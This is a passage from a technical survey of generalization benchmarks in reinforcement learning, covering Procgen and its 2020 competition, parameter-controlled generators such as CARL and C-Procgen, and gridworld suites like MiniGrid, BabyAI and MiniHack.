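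Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large random set contains levels of every difficulty, so an agent can learn skills on the easy ones that it needs for the hard ones, even though the levels aren't sorted by difficulty. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. In each of eight games, they picked one hard level on which random play almost never finds a reward. PPO trained only on that level, with no easier ones to learn from, scored zero in every game after 200 million steps.

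One Procgen experiment trained agents on a fixed, Atari-like sequence of levels. Each episode began on the first level, moved to the next when the agent succeeded, and ended when it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put random levels in the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The experiment used easy mode, so the difficulty of the levels does not explain this result well.

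### Network size and choice of algorithm

Cobbe and colleagues found that sample efficiency and generalization both improved significantly when they widened the IMPALA network by factors of 2 and 4, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16. One could reasonably have expected the larger networks to memorize more and generalize less. Nature-CNN, a smaller network that had learned to play CoinRun, almost completely failed to train on the full suite. An algorithm tested on Procgen with a small network could therefore look much worse than it is.

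The researchers also compared PPO with Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that learns from a large store of past experience. Both were trained and tested on the full distribution of levels, so the comparison measured learning speed. PPO was much more consistent, although Rainbow did significantly better in several games. Rainbow had at first learned almost nothing with its default settings. It improved after the researchers ran eight parallel copies and averaged their updates, but it remained unstable in some games, and they could not explain why. PPO became the standard baseline because it works tolerably in every game.

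### What more levels do inside the network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) searched networks trained on CoinRun for features, which are patterns of activity in a hidden layer that respond to something in the image. They checked how each feature affected the network's estimate of its chance of success. In a well-trained network, they found features for coins, saws and enemies. To test this interpretation, they edited the weights to make the agent blind to saws. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while failures from other causes hardly changed.

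By contrast, when a network was trained on only 100 levels, its estimate of success rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left. Its features also responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

The researchers then trained two networks on each of seven training sets. Two of the researchers independently rated eight features per network, without being told how many levels the network had been trained on. The figures below are averaged over the two networks, and the feature ratings are also averaged over the two raters.

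| Training levels | Test levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training scores don't reveal this change. Hilton and colleagues suggest that interpretable features appear when the training levels are diverse enough to make general features useful to learn. Their "diversity hypothesis" adds that the diversity must be of the right kind. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects, and the interpretable features detect objects. Its colors and textures hardly vary, and the layer that detects them seems to rely mostly on memorized color patterns.

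The ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the training set's size from the graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The rise from about 15% to about 85% is too large for the disagreement between raters to explain, but it was measured in only one game.

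### The 2020 competition

Published methods can be tuned to the 16 public games, even if the test levels are new. The organizers of a competition at the NeurIPS 2020 machine learning conference guarded against this with four unreleased games: *Caterpillar*, *Gemjourney*, *Hovercraft* and *Safezone*. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

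Contestants submitted training programs instead of trained agents. The organizers ran each program separately on every game, with 8 million steps and at most two hours on one GPU. Every agent therefore trained on the game it played, and the hidden games tested whether the training method worked on an unfamiliar game. The hidden games made up half the score in the second round. In the final, all 20 games counted equally, so the hidden ones made up a fifth of the score.

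The competition drew 545 registered participants, and ten teams reached the final. In the generalization track, agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 1,000 random levels. The sample-efficiency track had no limit on training levels. The scores below are mean normalized returns from the best of three trials, so every team's score is slightly inflated.

| Team | Base algorithm | 200 training levels | Unlimited levels |
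|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gamma | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Joao Schapke | Policy-on Policy-off Policy Optimization | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.20 | 0.37 |

TRI, the team from the Toyota Research Institute, won both tracks. It built on Phasic Policy Gradient, which extends PPO by partly separating learning to choose actions from learning to estimate future reward, so that the latter can reuse more of the agent's experience. TRI added random image shifts as data augmentation, reward normalization, and a small penalty for doing nothing.

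More surprisingly, MSRL placed second in generalization with plain PPO, according to the ranking by Mohanty and colleagues, although they also write that the top two teams both used Phasic Policy Gradient. MSRL used L2 regularization, a larger network and an extensive search for good settings, and scored more than two and a half times as high as the baseline, which used the same basic algorithm. Much of the apparent advantage of better algorithms on Procgen may therefore come from better tuning. MSRL also found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalization or dropout, all of which had helped in CoinRun.

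Test levels came from the same distribution in both tracks, so the difference between a team's two scores shows how much the limit of 200 levels lowered its performance. The comparison is rough because teams could enter different programs in each track. Schapke came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, so fast learning and good generalization are evidently different skills.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

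Procgen is still far from saturated. The clearest figure for the suite comes from *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024). Jesson and Jiang widened the network, gave it several frames at once, and used convolutions over time as well as space. These changes reduced the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a normalized return of 1, from 0.58 to 0.36, which matched or exceeded the best methods of the time. A gap of 0.36 is equivalent to a mean score of about 0.64 if scores above 1 count as 1. Unsolvable levels can account for only a small part of the remaining gap.

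Later results are hard to compare with this one because the protocols differ. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the easy protocol and normalizes scores for each run. *Impoola* also uses the easy protocol, but gives the hard protocol as 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, which is not what Cobbe and colleagues recommended. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) train agents on seven games entirely inside a simulation learned from recorded play.

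*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the easy protocol but divides each score by PPO's score on the same game. This shows whether a method beats PPO, but not how well it plays the game. Suppose PPO averages 3.7 in *BigFish* and a new method averages 7.4. The new method's score relative to PPO is 2.0, but its normalized return is only 0.16.

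Keshari gives raw returns for eight games and the score of a random policy on the same levels. The agents trained with PPO on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, and each figure is the average of six runs. The last column is calculated with Procgen's constants.

| Game | Random policy | PPO, sampled actions | PPO, most likely action | Normalized return, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FruitBot* | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 0.72 |
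| *Miner* | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| *StarPilot* | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 0.26 |
| *CoinRun* | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| *BossFight* | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.07 |
| *BigFish* | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 0.05 |
| *Dodgeball* | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| *Heist* | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The last column averages 0.19, close to the 0.20 of the competition's PPO baseline, which trained for the same number of steps. The agents had a third of the recommended training and did not use the usual reward normalization, so these scores were not attempts at a record. Still, the scores are uneven across games, and different methods do best in different games. A single average hides both of these differences.

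More training does not necessarily improve generalization. After 25 million steps, *Heist* agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, well above random play, but did no better than before on held-out levels. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes *Maze* and *Heist* as the hardest Procgen games for generalization, on which methods had until recently barely outperformed a random walk.

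The two middle columns come from the same trained networks. PPO's policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample an action according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In *Miner*, sampling scores five times as high as random play, while always taking the most likely action scores below random play. Keshari suggests that when no action has a high probability, an agent that always takes the most likely one can repeat a failing move indefinitely, though the experiments do not establish this. In the competition, Team Gamma's agent had also got stuck when it always took the most likely action, but it died early when it sampled freely, so the team made the sampling less random. Keshari also checked the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. All 11 that tested PPO-style agents on held-out levels sampled actions, which makes their scores more comparable,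 but nine of them had simply inherited the setting.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested pairs of large language models, one to plan and one to act, on 140 easy Procgen levels from seven games. The best pair, Claude Opus 5 as planner and Claude Sonnet 5 as actor, scored 25.75 out of 100. The score is an interquartile mean of normalized returns, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. The models had no training on Procgen levels for this test, while a PPO agent practises each game for millions of steps. They also had only 160 actions per level, which may be too few to finish the longer ones. Li and colleagues separately fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on examples of planning and acting, and it scored 9.12 at best.

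## Splitting levels by parameter

Procgen lets researchers choose levels only by seed, but other generators accept explicit parameters, such as gravity, friction, map size or the number of enemies. Researchers can then train an agent under weak gravity and test it under strong gravity, with everything else unchanged. Kirk and colleagues call such environments controllable, and regard a seed-only generator as a black box. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 generate levels from seeds, and several of those also accept parameters.

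### Three ways to split seeds

Seeds have no meaningful order, so a researcher can only vary how many to train on. Kirk and colleagues list three protocols:

- Train on one level and test on the full distribution. They found no seed-only suite that works this way, probably because it is so hard.
- Train on a small set of levels and test on the full distribution, as Procgen does with its 200 or 500 levels. A set counts as small if an agent can do well on it and still do badly on other levels.
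- Train on every level except a few held-out seeds. This is common with MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds, and with the dungeon game NetHack.

Holding out only a few seeds is a weak test, because an agent that trains on nearly all of them needs to do little more than avoid memorizing levels to pass. Kirk and colleagues still want this test to be the default throughout reinforcement learning, because the older practice was to test agents on their training levels.

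### Interpolation, extrapolation and unseen combinations

The researcher chooses a separate training range for each parameter. An interpolation test uses values inside these ranges, and an extrapolation test uses values outside them. The test gets harder as more parameters go out of range at once.

Researchers can also test combinations of values that the agent has only seen separately in training. Kirk and colleagues give an example with friction and gravity. In some training levels, friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. The table shows how they classify various test levels.

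| Friction | Gravity | What is new | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Nothing | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | The combination | Unseen combination |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The combination | Unseen combination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | The friction value | Extrapolation |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Both values | Extrapolation |

They also define an unseen combination geometrically, as a point inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains the set. This conflicts with their own example, where the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. Their two unseen combinations add up to only 1.4 and 1.0, so both lie outside it. Defining an unseen combination as one whose values were each seen separately in training fits the example and is easier to apply.

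The choice of parameters also affects what counts as extrapolation. On flat ground, a sliding object slows down at a rate proportional to friction times gravity. This product stays between 0.5 and 1 in training, but falls to 0.25 when both values are 0.5. For an agent that has to brake, this unseen combination is therefore also an extrapolation.

Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to depend on the type of parameter too. Some parameters have a natural order, such as the number of enemies, and others don't, such as the color scheme. Interpolating between ordered values is probably easiest, followed by new combinations that involve familiar unordered values. Extrapolating along an order is harder, and a completely new unordered value is hardest. They see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly. An agent would need other help, such as prior knowledge, suitable assumptions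 built into its network, or the ability to adapt during an episode.

### The case against seed-only suites

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its training levels and 60% of its test levels. The levels it fails might have more enemies, wider gaps or unfamiliar backgrounds. If the seed is the only control over the levels, a researcher can't tell which of these differences matter without labelling the levels or examining the generator's code. Setting a parameter to a chosen value usually takes even more work. Kirk and colleagues conclude that purely seed-based suites limit research, because they measure general progress but give little help to researchers working on a specific weakness.

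Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) argue in *CARL* that suites like Procgen test representation learning, or learning to extract useful information from input, better than they test generalization. In *Maze*, the whole level is on the screen, and an agent may fail because it has not learned to recognize the cheese. They also point out that Procgen's developers used the suite to show that one image-processing network was better than another.

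The objection is a fair warning about what a low score means, but it distinguishes too sharply between recognizing objects and learning how to respond to them. In CoinRun, as the number of training levels grew, networks developed more interpretable features and their test scores rose. Learning to recognize a saw in any level is a form of generalization, though Procgen can't measure it separately from learning what to do about the saw.

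The main defense of seeds is that they supply variety with little effort. A single integer produces a complete new arrangement of walls and enemies, which a list of friction values cannot do. People dispute how new such levels are, but Kirk and colleagues accept that generation is often the only good way to get a wide variety of layouts. They propose a compromise in which the generator fills in the details and the researcher controls the important factors. Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, generates its floor layouts but lets researchers control the visual features and, to some extent, the complexity of the layout. MiniHack offers similar control through a language for describing levels.

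### Tracing a failure to a parameter

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built an early test of this kind in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They made three versions of each of six control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The deterministic version keeps the standard parameters. The random version draws each parameter from a range around its standard value at the start of every episode. The extreme version draws each parameter from above or below that range. For an agent trained on the random version, testing on that same version measures interpolation, and testing on the extreme version measures extrapolation.

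They compared PPO and another standard algorithm, A2C, with two methods designed to improve generalization. EPOpt trains only on the episodes with the lowest rewards, and RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts for several episodes with the same parameters. The standard algorithms generalized better overall. They interpolated fairly well just from training on varied parameters, but extrapolation was harder. EPOpt helped only when it was combined with PPO and one of the two network designs, on tasks with continuous actions. RL² was difficult to train.

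The extreme version moves every parameter out of range at once, so researchers can't tell which one caused a low score. CARL, a library that Benjamins and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets them change one parameter at a time. It adds adjustable parameters to existing environments, including pole balancing, simulated walking robots, *Super Mario* levels and the design of RNA molecules. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 20 environments and 145 parameters. Nearly all of the parameters affect the dynamics, and only 4% affect the reward.

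One of their experiments used *Pendulum*, in which the agent swings a pole upright and keeps it there. They trained an agent on the standard settings, then tested it with one parameter at a time multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the limits on the starting angle and speed made little difference, but changing gravity, the pole's length, its maximum speed or the length of a simulation step often led to poor returns. The task was hard when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times its standard value, and abruptly became easier above that. A test that varied every parameter by seed would have averaged these effects together.

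Some extreme settings may be impossible for any agent, so Benjamins and colleagues propose training a specialist on each setting to estimate what is achievable. They did this for pole balancing with 64 different pole lengths, and compared the specialists with one general agent trained on all 64. The specialists scored at least 30 points higher on average, and the general agent completed around 40% fewer episodes. Most of the lengths were therefore manageable for an agent trained on that length alone. The difference shows the performance lost by using one policy for all the lengths, rather than a generalization gap, because the general agent had trained on these same lengths.

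### Showing the parameters to the agent

Unlike a maze's walls, gravity isn't visible in a single observation, so two levels can look identical but require different actions. Benjamins and colleagues illustrate this with an action that, from the same state, earns a reward of 10 in one context and only 1 in another. They prove that for any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both or the best actions differ in some state. In the second case, a policy that depends only on the state must be suboptimal in at least one context, while a policy that also receives the context can be optimal in both. An agent with memory may instead be able to infer gravity from how things move.

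CARL can hide the context or add it to the agent's observation as extra numbers. The results of adding it are mixed:

- In a walking task where the viscosity of the surroundings varied, agents that received the context learned faster and reached higher returns. The agents without it failed much more often in testing. Only agents that received just the viscosity, without the parameters that never changed, avoided a large drop in overall test performance.
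- In *Pendulum* with varying pole lengths, showing the context made no meaningful difference to the average return. The informed agents did better at some unseen lengths and much worse at others.

The researchers also tried Kirk and colleagues' protocols on pole balancing, training agents for 100,000 steps. They varied the pole's length and the time between the agent's decisions, called the update interval. One training set covered a full rectangle of values. The other two were L-shaped, like the friction and gravity example, and one of these never changed both parameters together.

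With the rectangular training set, both informed and uninformed agents did fairly well within the training range and in much of the area outside it. The informed agents coped better with long update intervals. Surprisingly, their advantage was clearest after training on the narrowest set. Benjamins and colleagues write that the informed agents received gravity and the pole's length, so it is unclear whether they also received the update interval.

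When pole length and gravity varied together, the uninformed agents did much better. The researchers suspect that the two effects partly cancel, so the agent doesn't need to know either value. Neither type of agent handled unseen combinations reliably, and extrapolation was worse. These are small tasks with two or three relevant numbers, so difficult images can't explain the failures.

### Exposing Procgen's parameters

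Procgen's generator has parameters too, but its developers fixed them in the code. In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) rewrote the code to expose over 200 of them across the 16 games, although they give the number as over 100 in a later paper. Researchers can set the size of a maze, the number of enemies, the agent's speed or the reward for an object. They can also change these settings between episodes and use different ones in games running in parallel. Each step takes about 10% longer than in the original Procgen.

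C-Procgen has no standard training and test ranges. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes results from different papers hard to compare, which is a disadvantage compared with Procgen's fixed set of 200 levels.

The main experiments are in a second paper, *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2024), which trained PPO on nine games for 25 million steps with unlimited easy levels and tracked progress separately for each combination of parameters. In *Ninja*, agents first mastered levels with few platforms and narrow gaps, and only much later those with many platforms, wide gaps and more bombs. Agents also learned easier levels first in other games. This is more direct evidence for the implicit curriculum that Procgen's developers had proposed to explain why training scores rise with more levels.

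The experiments also showed that agents spend much of their time on levels from which they learn little. The generator picks each combination of parameters at a constant rate, but hard levels often last longer and so make up more of the training data. PPO's loss, the error signal that drives its updates, is largest on levels of medium difficulty. Tan and colleagues measure this mismatch by dividing the average loss per step across all levels by the highest loss per step on any type of level. For example, if 20% of steps come from levels with a loss of 1 and 80% from levels with a loss of 0.25, the average is 0.4 and the highest is 1, so the result is 0.4. Games with low values tended to benefit more from a method that replays useful levels more often, though the comparison covers only eight games.

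When some parameter values were then removed from training but kept in testing, agents often did well on the values they had never trained on. But removing certain levels from *CoinRun*, *Heist* or *Ninja* made learning stall, apparently because those levels had prepared agents for harder ones. Removing others improved the overall score, perhaps because they had been too hard to learn from. More variety can therefore help or hurt, depending on which levels it adds.

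In *Leaper*, the agent crosses a road and then a river. In easy mode, the generator always makes equal numbers of road and water lanes, from zero to three of each, so new seeds never test an agent on unequal numbers, such as three road lanes and no river. Tan and colleagues added unequal combinations to the training levels, and agents moved on to the hardest original levels much sooner. Adding six combinations helped more than allowing all 16. Because the agents trained on the new combinations, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained only on equal numbers could handle unequal ones.

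C-Procgen can also label levels from ordinary seeds. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples 300 *Leaper* levels at random and records four measures of difficulty for each, including the number of car lanes. It divides each measure into three ranges, which gives 81 groups of levels. Training starts with the easiest group and, once the agent has made enough progress, moves to a neighboring group that is harder on only one measure.

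### Six thousand buildings

Parameters are especially useful when they correspond to something people already measure. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) generate 6,000 simulated buildings in which an agent controls heating and ventilation. There are 1,000 of each of six types, from houses to medium-sized offices. The commercial buildings vary in location, size, window area, insulation and air leakage. The researchers put 90% of all the buildings in the training set and 10% in the test set, with each location equally represented in both.

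They define four kinds of test, each with a different source of change:

- The goal changes, for example through new target temperatures or a penalty for using energy.
- The building changes, but not its type or its controls.
- The controls change, so that an agent trained to adjust only the airflow must also set the air's temperature.
- The type of building changes, for example from a shop to a warehouse.

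The results for changes of building cover 100 test houses. Each specialist agent trained on a single test house. A general agent switched to a different training house after every episode, and an informed agent did the same but also received five facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. All of the agents trained with PPO for 4 million steps.

The score is the agent's return divided by that of a conventional controller. Both returns are negative because the agent receives only penalties, so a lower score is better. The specialists did best by a wide margin, as expected, since they had trained on the test houses. The informed agent beat the uninformed one, which is closer to CARL's result on the walking task than to its result on *Pendulum*. The informed and uninformed agents both kept most houses near the target temperature but failed in a few, while the specialists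 were consistent.

All the houses are in one climate zone, and the split between training and test houses is random. This is therefore an in-distribution test, much like a split by seed, even though the generator exposes its parameters. The generator would also allow an out-of-distribution test, for example on houses larger than any in training, but Taboga and colleagues do not report one.

They also trained a single policy on four types of building at once. A medium office has 36 controls and a small one has 10, so they used a network that processes each room and piece of equipment separately. After a million steps, the policy beat the conventional controller in some of the 20 unseen buildings. They have not yet reported how well a trained agent performs with a new goal or a new set of controls.

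## Building custom tasks in gridworlds

Testing some kinds of generalization requires a task that no existing game contains. For example, a researcher may want to know whether an agent that has learned to fetch red keys and blue balls can also fetch a blue key. Researchers often build such tasks in gridworlds, which are flat worlds of square tiles where the agent moves one tile at a time. They can choose every object and decide exactly what differs between training and test levels.

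Gridworlds also remove most of the image processing, because the agent can receive a few numbers encoding each tile's contents instead of pixels. A low score is then less likely to mean that the agent failed to recognize something. Benjamins and colleagues objected that low scores on Procgen could reflect such failures.

Training also takes little compute, mainly because the tasks are small. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) reports that the MiniGrid library runs at over 3,000 steps per second on a laptop. This is no faster than Procgen, but some of the experiments below needed only 1.5 million steps per agent, compared with 25 million in Procgen's easy protocol. XLand-MiniGrid, a later suite in the same style, runs the simulation on GPUs.

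### Tiles, objects and missions

MiniGrid's developers wrote it mainly for graduate students at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and wanted code that students could read and change. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, describe a world of n×m tiles, each empty or holding an object such as a wall, a key, a ball or a goal. Keys, balls and boxes come in six colors. The agent typically sees only a 7×7 square of tiles in front of it. It also receives the direction it is facing and a mission, a line of text such as "go to the green ball". It has seven actions, including turning, moving forward and picking things up, and by default it earns a reward only when it completes the mission.

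To create a task, a researcher writes a function that lays out each new level. One example from Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues uses four commands to create an empty grid, surround it with walls, place a goal in the bottom-right corner, and place the agent on a random tile. Because the goal is always in that corner, an agent can solve every level by heading there, without learning what a goal looks like. Placing the goal at random would prevent this.

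The library also has ready-made tasks, which researchers still use. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) trains agents on six of them, including one where the agent needs a key to reach the goal and one where each river of lava has a single safe crossing.

In a MiniGrid experiment in *DRED* (2024), the generalization gap stayed close to zero only because agents did poorly on both the intended training set and the test set. The training methods adapted the levels to the agent, and agents did well on the levels these methods favored.

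Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues tested whether skills carry over from MiniGrid to Miniworld, a 3D library with the same programming interface. They trained a PPO agent to go to a named object in MiniGrid, copied parts of its network into a new agent, and trained that agent for 200,000 steps on the same task in Miniworld. Copying the part that estimates future reward improved learning by 4% on average, with a standard deviation of 3%. Copying the part that chooses actions made learning 9% worse, though the results varied widely.

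### Instructions built from parts

BabyAI adds a small instruction language to MiniGrid. Its grammar allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, a number that comes from combining a few dozen words:

- A description has 2 articles, 7 color options (six colors or none) and 5 location options (such as "on your left", or none). That makes 70 descriptions for each type of object. With four types, there are 280 descriptions, or 210 without doors.
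- A clause tells the agent to go to an object (280 options), pick up anything but a door (210), open a door (70), or put one object next to another (210 × 280 = 58,800). The total is 59,360.
- The word "and" can join two clauses, which gives 59,360 + 59,360², or about 3.52 × 10⁹ options.
- "Then" or "after you" can join two of those, which gives about 2 × (3.52 × 10⁹)², or 2.48 × 10¹⁹.

BabyAI has 19 tasks, called levels, each of which can generate any number of instances. The easiest take place in one 6×6 room. The hardest, BossLevel, uses the whole instruction language in a 3×3 grid of rooms. Instructions leave out some steps, so an agent that has to open a locked green door must work out that it needs a green key.

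For each task, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a network to imitate a million demonstrations by a hand-written program. On 512 validation episodes, the network completed at least 99% of missions in every single-room task but only 77% in BossLevel. Most long instructions in that validation set must have been new, because a million missions cover a tiny share of the language, but their parts had appeared in training. This was an in-distribution test, and a researcher who wants to test a new combination has to remove it from training deliberately, for example by deleting every instruction that mentions a blue key.

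Small changes to the surroundings greatly affected how quickly agents learned. With PPO, agents needed about 16,000 to 17,000 episodes to learn to reach a red ball when the other objects were all grey boxes and an agent could simply look for anything red. They needed 261,000 to 334,000 episodes when the other objects could have any color and shape.

### Holding out the blue key

Suppose a researcher builds the blue-key test in MiniGrid. Each training level is a room with a red key, a blue ball and a grey box on random tiles. The mission is either "pick up the red key" or "pick up the blue ball", with equal probability, and the episode ends when the agent picks something up. No blue key appears in training. Each test level contains a blue key, a red key and a blue ball, and the mission is "pick up the blue key".

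The test levels need the other two objects because, if the blue key were the only object, an agent could succeed by picking up whatever it found. BabyAI's simplest task has only one object, so an agent can solve it without understanding any language. With three objects in the room, the agent's mistakes show which words it follows. The table is based on the assumption that the agent is equally likely to pick any object that fits those words.

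| What the agent follows | Training success | Test success | Mistakes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 33% | 33% | Red key and blue ball |
| Color word only | 100% | 50% | Blue ball |
| Object word only | 100% | 50% | Red key |
| Both words | 100% | 100% | None |

A test score near 100% would show that the agent can combine a familiar color and a familiar shape in a pairing it has never seen, but not that it can handle a new color or put the blue key next to something.

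Failure would be weaker evidence, because every key in training is red and every ball is blue. Either word is enough to identify the object, so the agent has no reason to learn both. A score of 50% might only mean that it learned to use one word and ignore the other. The researcher can fix this by adding missions with red balls, green keys, green balls and blue boxes, and by often putting two objects of the same color or shape in one room. The agent then needs both words to do well in training, and a failure on blue keys would be better evidence that it can't recombine them.

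The researcher also needs a second test set, with familiar missions in new rooms. If the agent fetches red keys in 98% of new rooms and blue keys in 50%, the new pairing is probably the problem. If it completes only 60% of the familiar missions, it hasn't learned the basic task well enough for the researcher to draw much from the blue-key score. The researcher also needs several training runs, because one agent may learn to rely on color and another on shape.

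An accidental cue can make the test results misleading. Suppose the code always puts the key on the left, the ball on the right and the box in the middle. An agent could learn to go left whenever the mission contains the word "key". If the test levels also put the blue key on the left, this agent scores 100% without looking at any object. If they place objects at random, it scores about 33%, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it can't combine colors and shapes.

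Random placement in both sets removes this cue, and comparing scores for keys on the left and on the right would reveal it. Another check is to train an agent without the mission text. This agent can't do better than 50% on the original training levels unless something else indicates the target, such as code that always puts the target closest to the agent.

### From a description file to a dungeon

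MiniGrid has few object types and simple rules. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) presents a richer set of parts, taken from NetHack. MiniHack lets researchers use more than 580 types of monster and 450 items without programming their behavior. For example, a towel can serve as a blindfold or, when wet, as a weapon. However, some MiniGrid tasks, such as the blue-key test, would not work in MiniHack because NetHack's keys have no colors.

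Researchers specify a MiniHack task in a description file, a format that NetHack's developers created for their own levels. The file can fix some features and leave others to chance. One example is based on a task called HideNSeek, in which the agent tries to reach a staircase without being seen by a powerful monster. In words, the file gives these instructions:

1. Draw an empty room of a fixed size.
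2. Turn about a third of the floor tiles into clouds, then a quarter of the remaining ones into trees. Both block the view, but only trees block movement.
3. Clear two wandering paths between opposite corners, so that trees can't cut a corner off.
4. Put an apple on a random tile in a 4×4 area near the middle.
5. Shuffle a list of six monster classes, including dragons and trolls, and a list of three corners. Put a monster from the first class in the first corner and the staircase in the last.
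6. Start the agent in the fourth corner.

MiniHack passes the file to NetHack's level compiler, and the game makes new random choices for each level. The monster class, the corners and the apple allow 6 × 6 × 16 = 576 arrangements, before counting the clouds and trees. A researcher could create an out-of-distribution test by removing trolls from the training file and using only trolls in the test file. Researchers who don't want to learn the format can build levels with Python commands instead.

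### What the MiniHack baselines learned

Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents with IMPALA, a standard algorithm that spreads the work over many simulators. On the navigation tasks, they also tried two methods that give extra reward for exploration. The agents learned many small tasks but failed on harder versions:

| Task | Learned | Not learned |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key and unlock a door | 5×5 room | 15×15 room |
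| Kill a monster with a wand | Wand already in the agent's pack | Agent must pick up the wand, kill the monster and reach the stairs |
| Cross a river of lava | Agent starts with a useful item | Agent must find and use one of several items |
| Pass through two rooms | Plain rooms | Monsters, locked doors and lava together |

With four rooms instead of two, agents made progress only in the plain version and the one with monsters. In another task, agents had to push boulders into a river to make a bridge, and they earned no reward when the level also had monsters and lava.

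Samvelyan and colleagues interpret the key-and-door result as a failure to generalize at scale, but I think it is better evidence of a failure to explore. They trained and tested on the full distribution of levels for each task, so the agents in the 15×15 room had practised there and still not learned the task. An agent that moves at random is much less likely to find the key and then the door in the larger room, and it gets no reward unless it finds both. Samvelyan and colleagues themselves classify the task as a test of exploration. They recommend splitting levels by seed to measure generalization, but did not do so for these baselines.

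One zero-shot test used a different task from training. An agent trained only in 5×5 rooms, where a second learning program placed walls, lava, monsters and locked doors, got better at the two-room version that combines all the hazards. The IMPALA agents had made no progress on that version despite training on it directly. The algorithms differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that practice in small rooms can help an agent that would rarely find a reward in the larger task.

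### Lava, swords and shields

Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes two MiniGrid-based environments made to test agents under changes in the distribution of levels. In RandDistShift, the agent crosses a field of lava to a goal on the opposite edge. Touching lava ends the episode, and only the goal gives a reward. A parameter δ sets the probability that each tile in the field is lava, and the generator guarantees a path to the goal. The agent sees the whole grid, so it doesn't need memory or exploration to locate the goal.

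In the 12×12 experiments, agents were trained at δ = 0.4 and tested at 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. Zhao calls all four test settings out-of-distribution, but some are closer to training than others. If 120 tiles can hold lava, and we ignore the guarantee of a path, a training level has 48 lava tiles on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The average is 42 at δ = 0.35 and 54 at 0.45, so many of those test levels could easily have come from the training distribution. At 0.25 and 0.55, the averages are 30 and 66, so few test levels have a lava count that is common in training.

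An earlier experiment on 8×8 grids also changed the direction of travel. Agents trained at δ = 0.35 on levels that they crossed from left to right or right to left, with a new level for every episode. The test levels ran from top to bottom or bottom to top. An agent without planning and two planning agents learned the training distribution equally well, so an in-distribution test would not have shown a difference between them. On the test levels, a planning agent that considers only a few relevant objects at each step performed best.

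On the 12×12 grids, Zhao varied the number of training levels from one to unlimited. With 50, the ordinary agent did well in training but badly on the test levels. Skipper, a planner that breaks a route into shorter stretches, did significantly better on the test levels. But when every training episode used a new level, the ordinary agent did about as well as Skipper in testing. Skipper's main advantage was therefore that it needed fewer levels, which matters when new ones are hard to make. Director, another planner, did well when trained on a single level but got worse quickly as the number of training levels grew.

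SwordShieldMonster adds a required order of events. The agent must collect a sword and a shield, in either order, before it reaches a monster guarding treasure. If it arrives without both, the episode ends with no reward. The agent can't drop either item, so it can't return to some earlier situations.

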